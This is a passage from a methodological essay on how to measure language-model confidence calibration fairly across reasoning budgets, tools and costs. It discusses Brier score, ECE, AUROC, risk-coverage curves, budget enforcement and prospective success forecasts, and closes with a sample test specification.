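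Equal token counts don't make the comparison entirely fair, either. The ten samples can run in parallel, so they may take much less time than one long chain of reasoning. The count of about 220 tokens also seems to cover only the ten answers, not the work of the second model that sorted them by meaning.

A bigger problem is that the methods scored different answers. Semantic entropy scored the most common of ten immediate answers, which was right on only 25% of the mathematics problems, while reasoning raised accuracy to 56%. Reasoning may have corrected the most obvious mistakes and left the convincing ones, which would make the remaining answers harder to rank.

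An invented example with ten questions shows how large this effect could be. Without a calculator, the model gives 90% confidence to four right answers and three wrong ones, and 40% to three other wrong answers. With one, it corrects the three answers it had given 40% and raises its confidence in them to 90%. No answer gets worse and the number of mistakes halves, but AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.50. So AUROC can mislead in the opposite direction from ECE. A fairer test of two confidence methods would apply both to the same answers.

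Calibration scores also depend on the number of answers sampled. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured confidence as the share of a model's sampled answers that agree with a given answer. When they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, the average RMS calibration error of six models fell from 0.436 to 0.339. This may be partly because every answer agrees with itself, so even a guess gets a confidence of at least 25% with four samples, compared with a minimum of about 6% with 16.

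### How to make a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires scoring the same questions in every setting, including the ones a model refuses. On *ConfidenceBench*, for example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence.

The grading also has to be equally accurate in every setting. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compared four small open models and at first ranked Mistral's confidence as the most informative. But the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and only 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. After a correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its confidence fell to third in the ranking. Search and longer reasoning can change how a model words its answers, so the same kind of grading error could be mistaken for an effect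 of the budget.

Since every question appears in both settings, the tester can subtract one squared error from the other for each question and average the differences. This removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. Suppose the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.35 in each setting and a correlation of 0.7 between settings. With 500 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference in Brier score is about 0.024. With a separate set of 500 questions for each setting, it would be about 0.043, and the tester would need around 1,700 questions per setting to reduce it to 0.024.

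A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two models' ECE or AUROC, even though neither metric is a simple average over questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues draw 2,000 random samples of the questions, with repeats, and keep both models' results for each question together. They recalculate the difference for each sample and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. ECE needs particular care because sampling noise raises it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 50% confidence to 100 answers in one bin, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 4 points between confidence and accuracy.

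Random confidence, which Han and colleagues used as a baseline, is easy to beat, so a model that fails to beat it clearly has a problem. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy is harder to beat. Its ECE is zero, which makes it useless as a baseline for ECE, but it works well with the Brier score.

The choice of baseline can change how a result looks. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score for random guessing, 0.1875, as their baseline, and five of their fifteen models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the human volunteer both did better, with nearly equal scores of 0.103 and 0.105. But Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%, so a constant confidence equal to each one's accuracy would have scored 0.143 for Gemini and 0.208 for the volunteer. Against that baseline, Gemini's confidence improved the score by 28% and the volunteer's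 by about 50%. One volunteer and 200 questions are too few for a firm conclusion about people and models, but the example shows how much of a good Brier score can come from accuracy.

The same study found that GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. These scores alone don't show whether the improvement over low effort came from better answers or better confidence estimates. Dividing each score by its own constant baseline would help separate the two.

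**Risk–coverage curves.** Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, the tester accepts the most confident answers first and then gradually accepts the rest. In the calculator example, the curve gets the comparison right where AUROC didn't:

| Coverage | Risk without the calculator | Risk with the calculator |
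|---|---|---|
| 70% | 43% | 30% |
| 100% | 60% | 30% |

The calculator is better at both levels. Its risk is the same at both, which correctly shows that confidence no longer helps the user choose which answers to accept. Jurayj and colleagues collected data for such curves at 76 reasoning budgets by varying the confidence threshold at each one.

These curves are the best guide for someone choosing a system, because they show how many mistakes will get through at a given workload. Accuracy also affects the curves, so they don't isolate self-knowledge. To isolate it, Cacioli measures the share of uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that the model's confidence removes. In his experiment, this measure ranked the four models in the same order as the accuracy they gained from withholding low-confidence answers. The two orders would match by chance once in 24 times.

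### Is calibration enough?

Matta and colleagues argue that testers should stop treating calibration as the main standard. They point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence, and that a model calibrated on a whole test can be badly miscalibrated on one of its topics. They also want confidence to obey the laws of probability. For instance, a model's confidences in all the possible answers to a question should add up to 100%, and rewording the question shouldn't change them.

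Matta and colleagues say that a coherent model should be at least as confident on an easier version of a two-step question that supplies the first step. For example, it should be at least as confident on "Which river flows through London?" as on "Which river flows through the city where Charles Babbage was born?" They sampled 16 answers per question from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, and its confidence was lower on the easier version for 31% of questions.

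This figure probably overstates how incoherent the model is. Suppose a question asks which river runs through an inventor's birthplace. A model that gives a 90% probability to Cambridge, and can correctly name the river there, should be about 90% confident in "the Cam". If the easier version of the question states that he was born in a small town whose river the model can't name, its confidence should fall sharply. The test counts this drop as a violation, although confidence fell only because the wrong birthplace was corrected.

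The result also relies on the assumption that the share of samples with a given answer equals the model's belief in it. Lowering the sampling temperature raises the share of the most likely answer without changing the model's belief. With 16 samples, the share also has a standard error of up to about 12 percentage points. Matta and colleagues accept that the violations could occur because this assumption fails. They reply that the shares would still be unsafe to use as probabilities, which is fair.

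These checks also don't remove the constant-confidence problem. When the same model stated its confidence as a number, it broke the two-step rule on only 4.9% of questions, mainly because it gave nearly 100% for everything. Matta and colleagues recognise this, so they report several measures together.

They compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that Nvidia had trained further on human feedback, and found that calibration and ranking moved in opposite directions. The RMS calibration error improved from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, so the Nvidia version's confidence was no better than guessing at finding mistakes. Anyone who looked only at calibration error would have preferred that version. The test used only 200 questions per task.

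Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that every test should include a published calibration score next to accuracy. They reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none gave one. They consider AUROC less useful in practice because it stays the same if a model raises all its confidences by the same amount.

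They are right that some decisions depend on the confidence value itself. If a wrong answer costs a company nine times as much as a right one earns, it should act only on answers with above 90% confidence, and it can't identify those from a ranking alone. But their case for calibration relies partly on ranking. They describe two models that are each right 90% of the time and prefer the one that is less confident when it is wrong, which good calibration alone doesn't guarantee. Their proposal works better with the Brier score, which they also discuss, because it rewards both calibration and good ranking.

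For a tester who can publish only one comparison between two settings, the Brier score against a constant baseline is better than ECE. If there is room for more, resolution and AUROC are also worth reporting, because a statistical correction can repair poor calibration but not poor resolution, as Zhu and Ebert note for weather forecasts. Fitting such a correction for a language model requires questions with known answers from the same setting. Li and colleagues found that training a model's confidence on medical exam cases worsened its Brier score on emergency admissions, so a correction fitted without search may not work with search on.

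## How to state a budget and hold a model to it

A comparison between two reasoning budgets means little if the model doesn't keep to them. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning to 256 tokens, it used 433 on average. When asked for 1,024, it used 735. Labelling these results "at 256 tokens" and "at 1,024 tokens" would imply a fourfold difference in reasoning, but the second run used only 1.7 times as many tokens as the first. A tester therefore has to choose how to enforce the budget and publish how many tokens the model used.

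### Ways to set the length of reasoning

| Method | What it controls | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | nothing directly, though the length may move toward the target | the stated budget may differ from the real one, and the wording may change accuracy |
| Provider's effort level | the model's general tendency to reason for longer or less long | the number of tokens varies from question to question |
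| Cap on the whole response | the most tokens a response can contain | some responses stop before giving an answer or a confidence |
| Forced end of reasoning | the most tokens before the answer | the model answers from unfinished reasoning |
| Forced continuation with "Wait" | the fewest tokens before the answer | the added word may make the model doubt an answer it had settled on |

Verma tested requests on GSM8K's simple mathematics problems with two open models.

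| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Both models exceeded small budgets and used less than large ones, apparently because each problem needed a certain amount of work whatever the prompt said. Usage also varied a lot between problems. When asked for 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B stayed well below the target on average but exceeded it on 15.7% of the problems. Verma concludes that a tester who needs a firm limit should enforce it in the software that generates the tokens.

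Requests worked no better on harder tasks. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, asked seven open models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens on programming problems. The share of responses that exceeded the limit fell substantially only for OLMo3-7B, from 36% to 22%. Two requests for brevity that gave no number cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points.

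With commercial models, a tester usually has to rely on the provider's setting. OpenAI's effort levels don't fix a number of tokens, and a numeric budget may not either. *Confucius Code Agent*, a 2025 study of a programming agent, ran Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking budgets of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and reports that this setting can't precisely control the length of the reasoning. Anthropic returned only a summary of the reasoning, so the study couldn't plot the success rate against the real length. Effort levels are still the right choice for testing a product, because they are what its customers can set.

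A cap on the whole response sets an exact limit, but it can ruin the score. Verma measured Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K while varying only this cap.

| Cap on the response | Accuracy | Responses that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 tokens | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 tokens | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 tokens | 93.18% | 0.2% |

At the smaller caps, the test mostly measured whether the model had room to finish. This problem is worse for models that reason before answering. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on, a 256-token cap left no room for an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. Accuracy had been 92.0% when the same model was asked for 256 tokens of reasoning, so "a 256-token budget" could describe either result.

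A response that stops early usually contains no confidence, so the calibration score depends on the value the tester fills in. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam records 100%, while *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) records 50%. If a cap stops 20% of the responses and the tester marks them all wrong, they add 0.20 to the Brier score when recorded at 100% and 0.05 when recorded at 50%.

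A larger cap doesn't always solve this. Twist and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per response, yet for several combinations of model and test, more than half the responses were cut off during reasoning. About 94% of all responses cut off this way contained a repeating loop, so most would probably have used up a larger cap too.

Forcing the reasoning to end avoids the missing answers. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that normally closes the reasoning, and the model answers with the tokens it has left. The best such limit raised CodeReason-7B's average accuracy on six tests by almost 20 points compared with not intervening. But OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning, and no single limit suited all seven models.

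A calibrated model should be less confident when it is interrupted, but that confidence applies to an answer it might never have given if it had stopped on its own.

Forced continuation, as in the experiments by Jurayj and colleagues, adds "Wait" to keep a model reasoning when it would otherwise stop. *SubTokenTest* (2026) combines this with a forced end so that every response has exactly the same amount of reasoning, and records the reasoning and answer tokens separately. An exact length suits experiments on assigned length, but a maximum alone is closer to ordinary use, where a model can stop when it has finished. Forcing a model to continue or stop requires control over token generation, which testers have with open models but generally not with commercial ones.

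### Tokens, calls, time and money

Two models with equal budgets in one unit, such as dollars, usually have unequal budgets in others, such as tokens or seconds. In a hypothetical example, model A costs $10 per million tokens and writes 50 tokens a second, while model B costs $2 per million and writes 150 a second.

| Limit for both models | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 tokens | $0.60, 20 minutes | $0.12, under 7 minutes |
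| $0.60 | 60,000 tokens, 20 minutes | 300,000 tokens, 33 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 30,000 tokens, $0.30 | 90,000 tokens, $0.18 |

Even the token column is not quite a fair comparison, because models divide text into tokens differently. Twist and colleagues therefore consider token counts most comparable within a single model. Tool calls vary more, since one might look up a single date while another runs a program that processes a thousand files.

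Models differ widely in how many tokens they use on the same tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models that used more tokens overall also used more on the 230 tasks that every model solved, so harder problems don't fully explain the difference.

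Most of these tokens were input, since an agent rereads its growing history before each step. Providers charge least for input they have recently processed, more for new input, and most for output. The same number of tokens can therefore lead to quite different bills, and a limit in dollars allows more computation after a price cut. How long a run takes depends on the hardware and how busy the provider's servers are.

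The right unit for a budget depends on the purpose of the test. Tokens suit a comparison of one model at several reasoning lengths. Money or time is better for choosing between products, because a customer has to pay or wait. The tester can record all of these units, whichever one sets the limit.

A limit is also a poor guide to how much a model will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can predict their own resource use, allowed up to 160 turns on SWE-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 used 12 on average and solved 71.9% of the tasks, while Qwen3 235B used 63 and solved 33.3%. Halving the limit would probably have made little difference to Claude, but it might have stopped many of Qwen's runs. As with tools, readers need to know both what was available and what the model used.

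Reporting average token use isn't enough. When Bai and colleagues ran a model four times on the same task, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Verma recommends publishing the cap, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of responses that hit the cap, and the conditions that made the software stop.

### A forecast needs a stated limit

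Prospective confidence is a model's estimate, before it starts a task, of how likely it is to succeed. The estimate is ambiguous without a stated budget, because a model may be unlikely to fix a program in one attempt but likely to fix it in thirty.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three open models for the probability that they would "complete this task successfully", on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. The prompt did not state a limit on time, tokens or attempts. Average predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 to 38 percentage points on one benchmark, TBLite, and by 15 to 41 points on a harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

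The researchers also ran each task 32 times, so we can see how much the missing limit matters. The predicted figures below are the success rates on TBLite plus the published gaps.

| Model | Average predicted success | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 80% | 42.0% | 85.0% |
| Tmax-9B | about 77% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 72.8% | 92.0% |

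All three models are overconfident if the question is about one attempt, but underconfident by 5 to 7 points if it is about 32. One attempt is the more natural reading, so the models probably were overconfident. On the harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were about 6 points too high even for 32 attempts. Still, the prompt did not rule out the 32-attempt reading.

The models also had no information about which agent program they would use. Qwen3.5-9B solved 43.1% of the TBLite tasks with one program and 25.0% with another, OpenHands. A forecast of 80% would be about 37 points too high with the first program and 55 points too high with OpenHands.

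In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) allowed each model 70 tool calls per programming task and asked, after every call, for the probability that it would succeed before the calls ran out. Models rarely reached the limit, but it gave the forecast a definite meaning.

To test whether models take a stated limit into account, a tester could ask for forecasts on the same tasks with one, four and 32 attempts allowed. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast should rise from 42% to 85% as the limit rises from one attempt to 32. The runs needed to score these forecasts already exist, so the tester would only need to collect the forecasts. If they stayed near 80% at all three limits, the model would be predicting something other than success within the limit.

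### Should the model know its budget?

A model told that it has 20 tool calls can save some for checking its answer. Without that information, it may still be gathering documents when the software stops it, and its low score would then partly reflect the lack of a warning that a well-designed product could provide. This is a good reason to state the limit, but it assumes the model can estimate how many calls its plan will use.

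BAGEN suggests that models are bad at estimating how much more of a budget they will use. Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs by five models on four kinds of task. They then replayed each run to the same model, stopping after every turn and adding a summary of what the run had used so far. The model had to give a range for how much more it would use or declare the task impossible. Because the questions came in a replay, answering them used none of the original budget.

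In all 20 combinations of model and task, models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On SWE-bench, even the best model's predicted range contained the true cost only 44.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues also found that models underestimated their token use when asked in advance, and that the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39.

This matters for calibration because a model that expects to need 40 calls but will need 90 is likely to be too confident that it will finish within 70.

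In runs that eventually failed, models also still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run the first time the model rated the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

These results support giving the model both the limit and a running count of what it has used. The count removes one source of error, but the model still has to estimate how much of the budget the remaining work will use.

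The argument against telling the model its budget is that doing so may change how it works. In experiments by Twist and colleagues, asking for at most 8,000 tokens made OpenReason-7B exceed the limit more often, while Qwen3-32B's accuracy hardly changed. If some models adjust well to a stated budget and others adjust badly or not at all, the test measures this skill along with calibration. That is reasonable when testing a product that shows the model its budget, but less so when studying how reasoning length alone affects confidence.

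Testers should always state the budget limit when they ask a model to forecast its success. When the model does the task itself, they can either state the limit if the product under test does so, or run each question with and without the limit stated and compare the paired results.

### Before, during or after the work

A model that states its confidence after solving a problem can draw on more evidence, so its estimate should be more accurate. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this on questions that need a single answer. Two models first estimated their chance of solving each problem, then solved it in a separate request, then saw their answer and estimated the chance that it was right.

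| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

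Asking afterwards usually helped, most clearly with Claude on mathematics, where the earlier estimate was no better than guessing. On logic puzzles, though, Claude's calibration and ranking both got worse. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) made the same comparison over nine datasets and also found that asking afterwards helped, though modestly. The gain was again largest on mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for the two commercial models but only from 0.59 to 0.62 for five open ones.

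The results differ for long programming tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 tasks. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and after it. The table gives the average estimates during and after the work.

| Model | Actual success | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | After |
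|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Claude was 31 points overconfident, 10 points underconfident or 34 points overconfident, depending on when the tester asked. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the falling estimates weren't a sign that the models had noticed particular failures. For all three models, estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards (for Claude, an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.55). With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

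Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking program reassures the reviewer, whereas an agent that hasn't seen one has to think about how hard the task is. This could explain why asking afterwards helped less here than in Kale's experiments, but the "before" conditions also differed. Kale's models saw only the question, while these agents could read the existing code.

The wording of the confidence question also changed the estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, confidence fell equally on successes and failures, so a fixed correction would have worked just as well. The search for bugs also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. Changing the confidence question may therefore change the budget too.

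Confidence doesn't always fall during a run. Barkan and colleagues found that all the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked through SWE-bench tasks, and that only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. This may be partly because the model doing the task also estimated its own confidence.

Estimates from different points in a run aren't directly comparable, because the number of steps can itself help predict the outcome. In three simulated environments, Hathidara predicted success from only the step number and the length of the output, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86. A model whose confidence merely falls as a run gets longer could therefore appear to predict failure. Comparing runs at the same step removes the information that the step number provides.

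If a model is meant to estimate its success before doing the work, the estimate has to come before any hidden reasoning too. Otherwise, a reasoning model could solve a short problem first and then report its confidence in the answer. Barkan and colleagues prevented this on single-step tasks by setting the reasoning budget to zero. Kale told the model not to solve the problem, which is easier to apply but harder to verify.

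### A specification for one imaginary test

Suppose a tester wants to measure how well open models are calibrated on 500 questions that each require a few facts and a calculation. The numbers below are examples, and the last column shows whether testers already follow each rule or whether it is inferred from the evidence.

| Item | Rule | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning limit | 8,000 tokens per run. The software then ends the reasoning and leaves 1,000 tokens for the answer. | Models often ignore requests, and a cap on the whole response can leave no answer. | Existing practice |
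| Choice of limit | Try several limits on 50 other questions. Choose one that few runs reach and beyond which accuracy barely rises. | Otherwise the score may mostly measure interruptions. | Existing practice |
| Software | Publish the exact versions of the model, the agent program and the program that runs the model. | Changing the agent program moved Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 18 points. | Existing recommendation, extended here to the agent program |
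| Tools | One search tool and one Python interpreter, with version numbers. At most 20 calls in total. | A different search tool changes both accuracy and calibration. | Existing practice |
| Sources | A fixed collection of documents published by 30 June 2026. | Every model can find the same pages, and others can repeat the test. | Existing practice |
| Attempts | Five independent runs per question, each scored as one attempt. | Results and costs vary between runs. | Existing practice |
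| Confidence before | Ask in a separate session, with the question and all the limits but no tools, and with reasoning switched off. | The model can't solve the question first. | Existing practice for single-step tasks, inferred here |
| Confidence after | Replay the finished run and ask for a percentage in neutral words. | The question uses none of the budget and can't change the answer. | Inferred from BAGEN's cost estimates |
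| What the model knows | All the limits, and a running count of tokens and calls. | A forecast needs a limit, and models underestimate their spending. | Stating the limit is existing practice; the running count is inferred |
| Runs that hit a limit | The model must answer with what it has. No answer counts as wrong, and the run stays in the results. | Leaving these runs out would probably remove many of the hardest questions. | Existing practice |
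| Missing confidence | Ask once more, then record 50%. Also publish the score with 100% recorded instead. | The choice can change the Brier score. | Recording 50% is existing practice; publishing both is inferred |
| Amounts used | For every run, record reasoning, answer and input tokens, tool calls, seconds and cost. Publish the median, the 90th percentile and the share of runs that hit each limit. | A limit doesn't show how much work the model did. | Existing for tokens; inferred for the full list |

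Before the work, the model would read the question and this text:

> You will have one attempt, with up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning and 20 tool calls. You can search a fixed collection of documents and run Python. There is no time limit. If you reach either limit, you must answer with what you have. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that your answer will be correct?

The wording makes clear that there is no time limit, since a model might otherwise act as if there were one. The tester would still record how long the model takes, which matters to users but depends too much on hardware to be a fair limit here.

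The tester would ask for the "before" estimate once per run and score each estimate separately. Suvarna and colleagues instead averaged five estimates per task. The Brier score of the averaged estimate is never worse than the mean score of the five, and it is often better. Averaging is a sensible way to get a good forecast, but it overstates the quality of the single estimate most users would see.

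The whole test would take 2,500 runs per model and at most 20 million reasoning tokens, plus 5,000 short confidence questions. A tester with less money could cut the runs per question from five to two before cutting the number of questions, since 500 questions with two runs each usually give a steadier average than 200 questions with five runs each.

A commercial model would need different rules for reasoning. The tester would choose an effort level, set a generous cap on the whole response, and publish the token counts the provider reports. If the tester couldn't switch reasoning off, they would ask the "before" question at the lowest effort level and check how many tokens the model used. A model that used 2,000 tokens before giving its forecast has probably started solving the problem, so the tester would report its estimate in a separate column.
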